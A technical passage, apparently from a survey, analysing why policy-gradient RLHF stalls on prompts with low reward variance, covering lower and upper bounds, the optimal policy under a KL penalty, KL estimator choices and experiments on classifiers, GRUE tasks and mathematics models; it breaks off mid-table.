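No step of the proof needs a limit on r^KL, so the new bound does not depend on λ. When V₀ falls by a factor of 1,000, the guaranteed delay becomes about 32 times longer instead of 10. The new bound is always at least 8√L times the published one. In the example with L = 512, it gives 0.0027 units of time, or about 2,700 training steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. This is still not a forecast of the actual delay, since the bound would shrink to about a quarter of a step if J were 100 instead of 1.

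For tabular policies, Razin and colleagues had already proved the exponent −1/2. With n training prompts and a standard deviation SD for the prompt in question, they found

t_γ ≥ 2n(1 − e^(−γ/2))/SD.

Only that prompt's reward variance appears, because a tabular policy has separate logits for each prompt, so training on one prompt doesn't affect the others. The factor n appears because each prompt's gradient has weight 1/n in the average.

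The exponent −1/2 can't be improved in general. Suppose λ is zero and the reward model gives every output the correct reward multiplied by a small number c. The policy then follows the same path as it would with the correct reward, but c times as fast. The reward's SD is proportional to c, so the time to reach any given gain is proportional to 1/SD. This is the mildest kind of low variance, since the reward model still separates good outputs from bad ones, only on a small scale. When the variance is low because good outputs are rare, the time grows faster than 1/SD.

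### The wait for a rare good output

The previous section used a tabular policy with two outputs, a good one with probability p = 0.0001 and reward 1, and a bad one with reward 0. For one prompt and λ = 0, gradient flow gives

dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)².

One factor of p comes from softmax, where a small change in an output's logit changes its probability by about p times as much. The other comes from the policy gradient, which weights each output by its probability. SFT doesn't have this weighting, so SFT on the good output gives dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)². The table compares the time until the good output reaches a probability of 50%.

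| Bound or method | Time |
|---|---|
| Lower bound, published theorem for general policies | 0.15 |
| Lower bound, Cauchy–Schwarz version | 39 |
| Lower bound, tabular policies | 44 |
| Exact time, policy gradient | 5,009 |
| Upper bound, tabular policies | 640,000 |
| Exact time, SFT | 5.1 |
| Exact time, natural policy gradient | 9.2 |

The exact time for the policy gradient is close to 1/(2p), and the reward variance is close to p, so the time grows as 1/SD². For SFT it grows as ln(1/SD). Razin and colleagues proved the same rates for linear classifiers in 2023, and here the extra factor of p accounts for the difference between the two rates. All of the lower bounds are shorter than the actual time because they must also hold in cases such as the scaled-down reward, where training leaves its starting point sooner.

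The upper bound in the table is the good news in the 2025 paper. For a tabular policy, with suitable rewards and a small enough λ, Razin and colleagues proved that the time is at most of order 1/π(y⁺|x), where y⁺ is a good output and π is the initial policy. For a single good output the bound is

t_γ ≤ 4n/((1 − ρ)²Δ) · (1/π(y⁺|x) − 1/ρ).

Here Δ is the gap between the reward model's score for y⁺ and the initial average score, and ρ is a probability for y⁺ high enough to guarantee the gain γ even if every other output earns the lowest possible reward, −1. In the example, ρ is 0.75. An output with a probability of 1% therefore leads to a wait proportional to 100, which is manageable, but the wait for a one-in-a-billion output may not be.

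This result requires that any competing output the reward model also scores above average start with almost no probability, and that the penalty be extremely weak, with λ below about 4 × 10⁻⁸ in the example. The second condition is much stricter than necessary in this example. Solving the equation with λ = 0.05 gives a time of about 5,290, only 6% longer than with no penalty, because the policy stays close to π_ref for most of that time, where the penalty is tiny.

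Natural policy gradient, the last row of the table, corrects for the way softmax shrinks changes to rare outputs. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of a matrix that measures how strongly each parameter change affects the output probabilities. For a tabular policy, each output's probability becomes proportional to π_ref(y|x)·e^(rt). The ratio of good to bad output probabilities therefore grows exponentially, so the wait is about ln(1/p).

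The method is hard to apply because its matrix has one row and one column per parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the matrix would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, and Razin and colleagues call the method impractical for large language models. The figure of 9.2 also assumes exact gradients, whereas most sampled groups would not contain the good output.

### What the proofs assume

The lower bounds depend on softmax, which keeps the score function bounded. If the parameters were the output probabilities themselves, the slope of the expected reward with respect to the good output's probability would be 1 no matter how rare that output was, and training would not stall in this way.

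The theorem also assumes exact gradients. Gradients estimated from samples push the parameters in random directions, so a policy can move further than the theorem allows even when its expected gradient is close to zero, though this random movement isn't expected to improve its outputs. Over a fixed training time, the typical distance of this movement shrinks with the square root of the learning rate.

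A large enough step could escape a flat region, but in the two-output example, reaching 50% in one step would take a learning rate of about 46,000, which would ruin the policy on any prompt with varied rewards. The theorem does not cover Adam, but Adam still helps little when a few prompts with varied rewards dominate the batch.

The Jacobian bound covers the whole period up to t_γ, so a network whose Jacobian grew sharply during training could leave its starting point sooner. Razin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that it does not prevent stalling in practice, because reward variance strongly predicted the rise in reward in their experiments.

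The assumption that rewards are bounded matters less, since the published proof needs it to control r^KL, while the Cauchy–Schwarz version needs a bound only on the reward that measures the gain. When training starts at π_ref, V₀ is just the variance of the reward. If a run resumes from a later checkpoint with the old reference, the Cauchy–Schwarz version still holds, but V₀ must include the variance that the penalty has already added. Resetting the reference to the current policy removes this added variance.

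### When training loses a good output it already had

Older theory covers the whole path to the optimum, not just the first stretch. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that exact policy gradient with a tabular softmax policy closes the gap to the best reward at a rate of order 1/t, and that in general it can't close it faster. The constants depend on the problem and the starting policy. In the two-output example, the equation for p is symmetric, so going from 50% to 99.99% takes another 5,009 units of time.

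Mei and colleagues also found that an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied, makes the policy converge exponentially fast to the optimum of the objective with the bonus. This optimum differs from the policy with the highest reward. An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, so this kind of penalty can speed up the last part of training.

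Training can take far longer in problems with many successive decisions. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs tabular problems in which the number of training steps is at least the number of states raised to a power that grows exponentially with the effective horizon, which is roughly how many decisions ahead rewards still count. This happens even with exact gradients and a favourable starting policy. The construction does not carry over directly to the RLHF setting of this section, because there a whole output counts as one choice with one reward.

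In the single-choice setting, a stall can also begin late in training, because a good output may become rare. Suppose outputs A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%. The average reward is 0.82, so training raises the logits of both A and B. But B is eight times as common as A, so its logit rises about 3.6 times as fast. After softmax, the probability of A falls, even though A is the best output and the average reward is rising. A recovers only once C has almost disappeared, and its probability then grows at a rate of about 0.2 times the square of that probability. The upper bound for tabular policies excludes competing outputs like B.

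*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves how severe this can become. It measures coverage for one prompt as 1/π(best outputs), the expected number of samples needed to draw a best output, so lower is better. In the paper's construction, the starting policy needs at most 6 samples. Yet exact policy gradient on a tabular policy first raises that number to about e^(1/√ε), ignoring constants in the exponent, where ε is the allowed gap to the best reward. The number of training steps needed to get within ε of the best reward is at least proportional to the same quantity. Drawing a handful of outputs from the starting policy and keeping the best would have solved the problem at once.

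Initial reward variance gives no warning of such a stall, because the lower bounds constrain training only when that variance is low.

When gradients are estimated from samples, the probability of sampling a correct output matters from the start. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies models that generate token by token, with only a final linear layer trained and a reward of 1 for the single correct output and 0 for everything else. If the policy that draws the samples gives the correct output a probability of at least α, the number of reward evaluations needed grows like 1/α, and no method can do much better in general. If the starting model is hardly better than random guessing, this number can grow exponentially with output length.

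Rewarding the policy after every token, based on whether the output is correct so far, removes this exponential dependence because the policy then has to find only one correct token at a time. In a simulation by Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, the correct outputs for some prompts started with a probability near zero. Their probability stayed near zero when the reward came only at the end, and rose when a reward came after every token.

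Experiments with language models are consistent with this result. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that trained models to produce a specific quotation, rewarding only success. The unmodified Qwen3-8B base model, which had almost no chance of producing the quotation, failed completely. On a task that needed a chain of reasoning, a model that had first learned the correct derivation through SFT reached about 85% exact matches, while the base model stalled near 10%. These results don't show how much of the failure came from the small expected gradient and how much from the difficulty of sampling a success, since both occur when success is rare.

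Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's guarantee requires the sampling policy to keep the correct output's probability above α throughout training. Huang and colleagues construct an example showing that a policy that trains on its own samples may not meet this requirement.

A KL penalty to the starting model does not prevent the loss in their construction. The policy can come within ε of the best reward only if λ is of order ε or smaller, and a penalty that weak counteracts the loss only after the best output has become extremely rare. Even a stronger penalty has little effect by then. With λ = 0.05, an output whose probability has fallen from 0.1 to 0.000001 gains about 0.58 in r^KL, but the gradient on its logit multiplies that bonus by 0.000001.

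Huang and colleagues show that a strong penalty works if the reference is updated during training. Each round penalizes the policy for moving away from the current reference, then makes the resulting policy the new reference. If every round reaches its exact optimum, the best outputs never become less probable than they were at the start, and the gap to the best reward after k rounds is at most λ ln(C)/k, where C is the starting coverage. With λ = 1 and C = 6, a gap of 0.01 takes about 180 rounds. For a simplified PPO without clipping, which solves each round only approximately and trains a linear layer on fixed features, the total number of gradient steps grows roughly like C/ε³. This is slow, but it avoids the exponential time that training can take with a fixed reference.

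## When the KL penalty itself keeps the best policy near the start

When rewards barely vary, training has stalled only if the optimal policy for the objective is far from the starting policy. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy has an exact formula, so we can calculate that distance. For some prompts with low reward variance, the optimal policy is almost identical to the reference policy.

### The best policy under the penalty

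For one prompt, consider the policy

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/λ) / Z, where Z = E_ref[e^(r(x,y)/λ)].

E_ref averages over outputs sampled from the reference policy, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = λ ln(π*/π_ref) + λ ln Z. When we put this into the objective, the π_ref terms cancel and leave

φ = λ ln Z − λ KL(π ‖ π*).

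Z doesn't depend on the policy being trained, and the divergence is zero only when the two policies agree. So π* is the unique best policy, and the objective value of any other policy π is lower by λ KL(π ‖ π*). GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude from this in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that training with the penalty amounts to matching a target distribution, which the reward, the reference policy and λ fix in advance.

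The KL-regularised reward also takes a simple form:

r^KL = λ ln Z + λ ln(π*/π).

At the optimum the second term vanishes, so r^KL is the same for every output and its variance is zero. The raw reward r can still vary there, because the penalty exactly offsets the differences. Whenever the variance of r^KL is exactly zero, π equals π*. This is true even at the start, because if every possible output earns the same reward, the reference is already the best policy.

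A tiny variance means that ln(π*/π) is nearly the same across the outputs the policy is likely to produce, but that value can still be far from zero. If the policy produces nearly all of those outputs more often than π* would, by the same large factor, the variance is close to zero even though the policy is far from the optimum.

### When all the reward differences are small

Suppose every reward lies close to the average compared with λ. Write d = (r − E_ref[r])/λ for an output's scaled deviation. Then e^d is about 1 + d + d²/2, and π* is about π_ref · (1 + d). The average reward therefore rises by

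E_ref[r · d] = Var_ref[r]/λ.

The divergence KL(π* ‖ π_ref) equals this gain divided by λ, minus ln E_ref[e^d]. That is about Var_ref[r]/λ² − Var_ref[r]/(2λ²), so

KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ≈ Var_ref[r]/(2λ²).

With λ = 0.05 and a reward standard deviation of 0.005, the best policy's average reward is only 0.0005 higher than the reference policy's, and its KL divergence from the reference is 0.005. On a training chart, that gain would be indistinguishable from a flat line.

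*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any rewards, the gain exactly equals λ times the sum of KL(π* ‖ π_ref) and KL(π_ref ‖ π*). The approximations above are exact when rewards under the reference follow a normal distribution.

For other reward distributions, a small standard deviation is not enough to keep the best policy near the reference. The policies proportional to π_ref · e^(sr) form a path from the reference at s = 0 to π* at s = 1/λ. Along this path, the average reward rises with s at a rate equal to the current reward variance, so the total gain is the area under the variance curve. The formula Var_ref[r]/λ assumes that the variance keeps its starting value, but the variance can grow enormously if a good output is rare.

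### Two outputs, three cases

A tabular policy with two outputs shows both possibilities. Let p be the probability of the better output, Δ its reward advantage, and z = ln(p/(1 − p)) its log-odds, which start at z₀. The slope of the divergence with respect to z is p(1 − p)(z − z₀). Each of the two logits moves under gradient flow, which doubles the speed:

dz/dt = 2p(1 − p)[Δ − λ(z − z₀)].

Training stops when the bracket reaches zero, at z = z₀ + Δ/λ. The factor p(1 − p) affects only the speed.

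| Case | Starting p | Δ | λ | Initial reward variance | Best p | Shortfall in φ at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.99998 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.00074 | 0.0002 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.00000025 | 0.505 | 0.0000025 |

Only case A, the rare good output from the previous section, is a stall. The best policy almost always produces that output, but even without a penalty p needs about 5,009 units of time to reach 0.5, compared with 6.6 from a starting p of 0.1. In case B, the better output becomes about seven times as likely but remains very rare, because at λ = 0.5 the KL penalty for making it common would exceed the gain in reward. In case C, the policy closes most of the tiny distance to its optimum in about 40 units of time.

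Cases A and B have the same reward variance and, because the penalty is zero at the start, the same initial gradient. Lowering λ moves the optimum further away without making the first steps larger. Removing the penalty makes cases B and C stall. In case C, the best policy then always produces the better output, and raising that output's probability from 50% to 90% takes about 6,640 units of time.

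The better output has a probability of at least one half under π* when λ is at most Δ/ln((1 − p)/p), where p is its starting probability. In cases A and B, this threshold is 0.109. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with two high-reward regions. One has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of about −4.05 under the reference policy, while the other has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of about −5.95. Their formula predicts that the optimum switches to the better but rarer region when λ falls below 0.132. In their simulation, the switch occurred between λ = 0.15 and λ = 0.10.

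Some training runs change λ as they go. According to Lambert, the first work to apply RLHF to language models set a target divergence and used a controller that changed λ by up to 2% per update to reach it. In case B the divergence at the optimum is only 0.0008, so with any ordinary target the controller would keep lowering λ. After 76 updates λ would be below 0.109, and the policy would be stalled, having hardly moved.

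### Shrinking the rewards strengthens the penalty

The optimal policy π* depends on the rewards only through r/λ, so multiplying every reward by a constant c has the same effect on π* as dividing λ by c.

If the reward model in case A gave every output a tenth of its current score, the advantage would be 0.1 and λ would still be 0.05, so the optimum would be the one in case B. Compressing a reward model's scores slows training and also moves the best policy towards the reference. Because λ is hard to interpret without the scale of the rewards, comparisons between reward models should use the standard deviation of the rewards divided by λ.

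GRPO changes this ratio for each prompt because it divides the rewards by the group's standard deviation but usually doesn't divide the penalty. On the original reward scale, the penalty coefficient is effectively λ times the standard deviation. In case C, the initial standard deviation is 0.0005, so a λ of 0.05 acts like 0.000025. With large groups, GRPO would push p from 0.5 almost to 1 for a reward difference of 0.001. If that difference is only an error in the reward model, it would have been better to stay near the start.

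### How much reward a given divergence allows

The formula for the optimum also limits what any policy can gain, however someone trains it. Since φ never exceeds λ ln Z, the rise in average reward over the reference is at most

λ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ ln E_ref[e^d].

This holds for every positive λ, so we can choose the value that gives the tightest limit. Rewards are sub-Gaussian with constant σ² if ln E_ref[e^(s(r − E_ref[r]))] is at most s²σ²/2 for every s, which means roughly that extreme rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance σ². The limit is then λ KL + σ²/(2λ), and the best choice of λ gives

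reward gain ≤ √(2σ² KL(π ‖ π_ref)).

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves this bound and notes that no algorithm can exceed it. Rewards between −1 and 1 always satisfy the condition with σ² = 1, so a run whose KL divergence is still 0.02 can't have gained more than 0.2 in average reward.

Using the measured reward variance as σ² fails when good outputs are rare. In case A, the variance is 0.0001, while the smallest valid σ² is about 0.054. The best policy has a divergence of 9.21, and the valid σ² gives a bound on its gain of 0.9999, almost exactly the true gain. Using the variance instead gives 0.043, which would wrongly suggest that a stalled run had little left to gain.

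Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured how close several methods come to the best possible trade-off between reward and divergence, using a 1-billion-parameter model for summarisation and a 7-billion-parameter model for safety. Best-of-N sampling, which draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward, came close to this limit at every divergence they tested. PPO, GRPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, fell well below it, even in the best runs from an extensive search over settings.

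Those results show that the trained policies got less reward than they could have at their distance from the reference. They aren't evidence of stalling, because the policies had moved away from the reference. Best-of-N doesn't depend on a gradient, but it needed nearly 10,000 outputs per prompt to approach the limit at the largest divergences.

### The optimum depends on how the code computes the penalty

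Everything so far assumes that the algorithm follows the gradient of φ. In practice, the code estimates the penalty from sampled outputs, usually with one of three formulas:

| Name | Formula | Correct average value? | Multiplier of ∇ln π when used as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | ln(π/π_ref) | Yes | 1 |
| K2 | ½ (ln(π/π_ref))² | No | ln(π/π_ref) |
| K3 | π_ref/π − 1 + ln(π/π_ref) | Yes | 1 − π_ref/π |

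The exact gradient of the divergence has the multiplier ln(π/π_ref). K2 has the same multiplier, so its gradient is right as long as the samples come from the current policy, although its value is wrong. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) proves that using K2 as a loss gives the same expected gradient as using K1 in the reward. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines K3's value and K2's gradient in one estimator.

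GRPO usually uses K3 as a loss, and its gradient is close to the exact one only while the policy is close to the reference. When an output has become 1,000 times as likely as under the reference, the exact gradient multiplies the gradient of its log-probability by 6.9, while K3 multiplies it by 0.999. When an output has become a thousandth as likely, the multipliers are −6.9 and −999. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that K3's average gradient is that of the forward divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which mainly penalises a policy for dropping outputs that the reference often produces.

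This can decide whether standing still is correct. GX-Chen and colleagues show that with a forward penalty the best policy is

λ π_ref(y|x)/(Λ − r(x,y)),

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. In case B, this puts the best p at about 0.50 instead of 0.00074. The gradient at the start is exactly the same, so a policy that was right to stay put under φ has now stalled. In case A the best p falls to 0.95, and in case C it is still 0.505, because the two divergences nearly agree for small changes. These figures apply to outputs that count as a single choice. For longer outputs, K3 applies a forward penalty token by token.

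Shah and colleagues tested the effects on mathematics training with coefficients from 0.05 to 1. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every coefficient. K3 in the loss was stable, but K1 in the reward performed better. For Qwen2.5-7B with a coefficient of 0.05, the average relative improvement was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training data. With both stable versions, lower coefficients gave higher performance, which is consistent with the optimal policy moving away from the reference as λ falls.

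Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with a KL coefficient of 0.5. Using K1 as a loss made almost no difference compared with no penalty, as expected, because its gradient averages to zero. K2 and K3 kept the reward lower, and K2 kept the policy closer to the reference than K3 did.

When the samples come from an older copy of the policy, the estimators also need extra weights. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies which weights make the gradient exact for each version of the penalty. Liu and colleagues found that common implementations omit these weights when the penalty is in the loss. The same coefficient, such as 0.05, can therefore lead to different optima in different training libraries.

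### Tied good answers and a weak penalty

The ratio of two outputs' probabilities under π* is their ratio under the reference multiplied by e^((r₁ − r₂)/λ). If their rewards are equal, the two ratios are the same for any value of λ. The optimal policy under φ therefore doesn't make the less common correct answers more common relative to other correct answers.

If two outputs' rewards differ even slightly, a weak KL penalty makes the best policy strongly favor the better one. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, two outputs start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, and with λ = 0.001 the better one ends up about 10^43 times as likely. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that a KL penalty prevents this kind of collapse because every output keeps a probability above zero at the optimum. The worse output's probability does stay above zero, but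 at about 10^−43 it is too small to be of practical use.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer with either 1 or 2, rewarding both equally. With the ordinary penalty, the model ended up giving only one answer in all but one run, usually the answer the starting model preferred. The formula for π* explains why training didn't make the two answers equally likely. It explains the complete loss of one answer only if the starting model almost never gave that answer, so sampling noise and the training algorithm probably caused the rest of the shift.

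Their remedy adds to the reward of each good output in proportion to how rare it is under the reference, so that all good outputs are equally likely at the optimum. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, on the grounds that maximising average reward causes the collapse and the KL penalty only counteracts it. Under either objective, the model can still learn from a prompt whose answers are all correct.

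### Telling the cases apart

The initial reward variance can't separate case A from case B. Samples from the reference policy can, if they include the better output. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimate the gain at the optimum before any training by drawing n outputs from the reference, scoring them, and computing

Σ rᵢ e^(rᵢ/λ) / Σ e^(rᵢ/λ) − (1/n) Σ rᵢ.

The left-hand term is the average reward after reweighting the samples to match π*. In their experiments, the estimate usually settled with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt, but it needed more when λ was small.

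Suppose the better output appears once in 10,000 samples. With λ = 0.05, that sample gets almost all the weight and the estimated gain is 0.9999, but training will probably stall before achieving it. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 0.0006, so there is almost nothing to gain. If the samples' rewards have a standard deviation far below λ and no outliers, as in case C, the estimate will be close to Var_ref[r]/λ.

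The estimate can be badly wrong when the samples miss the better output. In case A, 10,000 samples miss it 37% of the time, and 1,000 samples miss it 90% of the time. When they miss it, the estimated gain is zero, just as it would be if no better output existed.

A failed search for better outputs is good evidence against a stall only if λ is large enough. If 10,000 samples from the starting model contain nothing better, then with 95% confidence the better outputs have a combined probability below about 0.0003. Suppose their rewards exceed the usual reward by at most 1. With λ = 0.5, their combined probability under π* is at most about 0.002, so the reward has almost no room to rise. With λ = 0.05, even an output with a starting probability of one in a billion could have a probability of 33% under π*, so ruling out a stall by sampling would take tens of billions of outputs.

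Later in training, the same reference samples can show whether a flat run has reached the optimum. At the optimum, ln(π/π_ref) plotted against the reward gives a straight line with slope 1/λ. With λ = 0.05, a reward difference of 0.1 should have changed the ratio of two outputs' probabilities by a factor of about 7.4. If the ratio has hardly changed, the policy has not reached the optimum. The samples should come from the reference because the current policy may no longer produce good outputs that training has made rare.

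## Experiments that compare prompts with low and high reward variance

The proofs imply that training will raise the reward on a prompt slowly if the model's likely outputs all earn about the same reward. Razin and colleagues ran the first tests of this prediction in 2023, on small models with up to about 220 million parameters. Some were classifiers, for which they could compute the exact gradient, and the others were language models that learned ordinary text tasks from samples. Other researchers have since sorted prompts by success rate in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

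### Classifiers trained with exact gradients

A classifier picks one label from a short list, so its policy has few possible outputs. Razin and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on MNIST (images of handwritten digits), the image network ResNet18 on CIFAR10 (small photographs in ten categories), and the language model BERT-mini on STS-B (sentence pairs labeled from 0 to 5 for similarity).

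In pretraining, each image had five correct labels out of ten, and each sentence pair had three out of six. The classifiers learned to spread their probability roughly evenly over the correct labels. In fine-tuning, each example had one correct label, which earned a reward of 1, and every other label earned −1. For 90% of the examples, this label was one of the example's correct labels from pretraining. For the other 10% it was not, so the classifier almost never chose it and nearly every choice earned −1.

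The table shows what this means for an image, assuming that pretraining spread the probability perfectly evenly and left an absent label with an illustrative probability of 0.001.

| Quantity at the start of fine-tuning | Correct label present in pretraining | Correct label absent from pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct label | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| Mean reward | −0.6 | −0.998 |
| Standard deviation of the reward | 0.8 | 0.063 |
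| RL gradient on the correct label's logit | 0.32 | 0.002 |
| SFT gradient on the correct label's logit | 0.8 | 0.999 |

Razin and colleagues looked up the reward of every label and computed the exact average instead of sampling labels. The correct label therefore contributed to every update on its example, however rarely the classifier would have chosen it, so poor exploration could not explain a failure to train.

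With all three classifiers, reinforcement learning (RL) started with a gradient near zero on the low-variance examples and didn't reach a high reward on them even after 5,000 passes through the data. It had no trouble with the high-variance examples. SFT had a substantial gradient on both groups and quickly reached the maximum reward on both, so the networks could learn the new labels. As a network learns a new label, the example's reward variance has to rise and then fall, because it peaks when the correct label has a probability of one half.

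Changing the learning rate made no noticeable difference, and plain gradient descent did even worse than Adam. This is probably because the gradients of the other 90% of examples also shrink once the classifier has learned them, and Adam, unlike plain gradient descent, then scales up the gradients that remain.

Razin and colleagues also tested low-variance examples with a fairly high initial reward by giving wrong labels a reward of 0.5 instead of −1. The reward on these examples was still difficult to increase with RL. However, the change also cut the gap between the rewards for right and wrong labels from 2 to 0.5, which makes the exact gradient four times smaller, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the starting reward. The gradient formula does isolate it, because adding a constant to every reward changes the starting reward but not the gradient.

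Because the researchers controlled which examples had low variance, the experiment is good evidence of cause and effect. There was no KL penalty, so the best policy always chose the correct label, and the flat rewards meant training had stalled short of that optimum. But the setting is artificial and covers only one source of low variance. With one correct label of probability p, the reward variance is 4p(1 − p), so the researchers could lower it only by making the correct label rare. The results don't show what happens when good outputs are common but a reward model scores them almost the same as bad ones.

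### Language models on the GRUE benchmark

For a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues used GRUE, a benchmark of text-generation tasks introduced in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2022). They trained GPT-2 on two datasets and T5-base on five, using either PPO or SFT on reference answers. On six datasets, the reward measured how closely an output matched a reference text. On IMDB, where the task is to continue a film review, a classifier scored how positive the continuation was.

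Razin and colleagues sampled ten outputs for each of 5,000 training inputs per dataset and used them to estimate the mean and standard deviation of the reward for each input. NarrativeQA (questions about stories), ToTTo (descriptions of tables) and CommonGen (sentences built from given words) had many inputs with a low mean reward and a standard deviation near zero. On such inputs, the pretrained model often continued the text instead of doing the task.

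Ramamurthy and colleagues give an example from NarrativeQA in which the input is the question "who is mark hunter?" followed by the plot of a film. One reference answer says he is a high school student in Phoenix. T5-base copied the start of the plot both before and after PPO, while a supervised model answered "a high school student".

The table gives the mean reward over the training data and the correlation between an input's initial reward standard deviation and the absolute change in its mean reward.

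| Dataset | Correlation, RL | Correlation, SFT | Reward before training | Reward after RL | Reward after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.493 |
| ToTTo | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.024 | 0.098 | 0.305 |
| CommonGen | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.130 | 0.163 | 0.224 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (summaries) | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.279 |
| IWSLT 2017 (translation) | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.175 | 0.239 | 0.226 |
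| DailyDialog (conversation) | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.191 | 0.224 | 0.189 |
| IMDB | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.831 | 0.890 | 0.880 |

On NarrativeQA and ToTTo, RL changed the model much less on inputs with low reward variance than on those with high variance, while SFT changed it more evenly across both. A variant of PPO that samples only from the more likely tokens gave similar correlations between reward variance and the amount of change.

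IMDB is different because most of its low-variance inputs already had a high reward. This left little room for improvement, so the correlation is high for both methods. The training inputs all came from positive reviews, which helps explain why the initial reward was 0.83 on the training inputs but only 0.50 on the test inputs.

In these correlations, a fall in reward counts as much as a rise. RL didn't raise the mean reward on NarrativeQA, so the correlation of 0.48 can't mean that it improved the high-variance inputs overall. Part of the correlation may be sampling noise. If an input's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1 both before and after training, the two averages over ten outputs will typically differ by about 0.036 even when the true mean hasn't changed. For an input with a standard deviation near zero, they will hardly differ. This noise matters less for SFT on NarrativeQA,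 where the real changes were much larger.

Razin and colleagues also compared whole datasets. For each dataset, they excluded inputs with a mean reward above 0.9 and calculated the 10th percentile of the initial reward standard deviation across the remaining inputs. This percentile is low when many inputs have almost no reward variance. The lower the percentile was, the worse RL did relative to SFT. SFT finished 0.39 ahead on NarrativeQA, 0.21 ahead on ToTTo and 0.06 ahead on CommonGen, while RL was slightly ahead on IWSLT 2017, DailyDialog and IMDB. The pattern also held for the 1st, 5th and 15th percentiles.

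This correlation across only seven datasets can't show that low variance caused the shortfall. Razin and colleagues point out that poor exploration could also explain it, since PPO had to find good outputs by sampling. SFT also had the advantage of training directly on reference texts, and most of the rewards measured similarity to such texts. That advantage is probably largest when the pretrained model doesn't yet do the task at all, which is also when reward variance tends to be low.

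### The KL penalty in the GRUE runs

Razin and colleagues describe their objective as plain expected reward, but their GRUE runs almost certainly included a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model. They used the default settings of Ramamurthy and colleagues, who include the penalty except in some comparison runs, and they don't list removing it among their changes. Their code, *ml rlgrad*, builds on AllenAI's *RL4LMs*, a training library in which every RL algorithm adjusts λ to keep the policy's divergence near a target.

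The KL penalty probably doesn't explain the flat reward on NarrativeQA. The penalty coefficient λ starts at 0.001 by default and can change by up to 4% per update, so it could reach at most about 0.05 after the run's 100 updates. SFT raised the average reward by 0.38. When one output's reward exceeds another's by that much, the optimal policy multiplies the first output's probability relative to the second's by about 10^166 at λ = 0.001 and about 2,000 at λ = 0.05. Unless good outputs were extremely rare and λ rose close to its maximum, the optimal policy was far from the starting one and the run had stalled.

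On IMDB, the sentiment score depended heavily on the KL penalty. The default λ starts at 0.1, and Ramamurthy and colleagues tried several target divergences. PPO raised the sentiment score from 0.49 to between 0.55 and 0.60 with targets from 0.02 to 0.1, and to 0.84 with no limit on the divergence. Without a limit, the text became less fluent and the model produced stock praise such as "worth watching" regardless of the review. Razin and colleagues report a test score of 0.57 for RL, which is in the range for runs with a limit, so the penalty probably kept the reward from rising further.

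### Larger models, sorted by success rate

When rewards are either 1 or 0, a prompt with success rate p has reward variance p(1 − p), so researchers can count correct answers to sort prompts by variance. They still need to separate prompts the model nearly always solves from those it nearly always fails, since both have low variance.

Prompts with no observed successes are common in mathematics training. *SPEED-RL* (2025) sampled 50 answers to each of 1,000 problems from DAPO-17k, a widely used training set. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B never solved 34% of the problems, and the 7-billion-parameter version never solved 25.8%. The true success rates on these problems may not be zero, since a model that succeeds about 5% of the time could fail 50 times in a row.

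Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, compared models' success rates on such questions before and after RL. They sampled 256 answers per question from models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and grouped the questions by the number of correct answers. The next table shows the gains for four of these groups on the 7,500 training questions. The last column is the chance that eight sampled answers are all right or all wrong. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) gives this chance as p^G + (1 − p)^G for G answers, where p is the probability that a single answer is right.

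| Correct answers out of 256 | Initial reward variance | Gain in success rate, percentage points | Chance of a zero-variance group of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | probably below 0.012 | 0.5 | probably above 91% |
| 1–4 | 0.004–0.015 | 0.6 | 88–97% |
| 17–64 | 0.06–0.19 | 24.7 | 10–58% |
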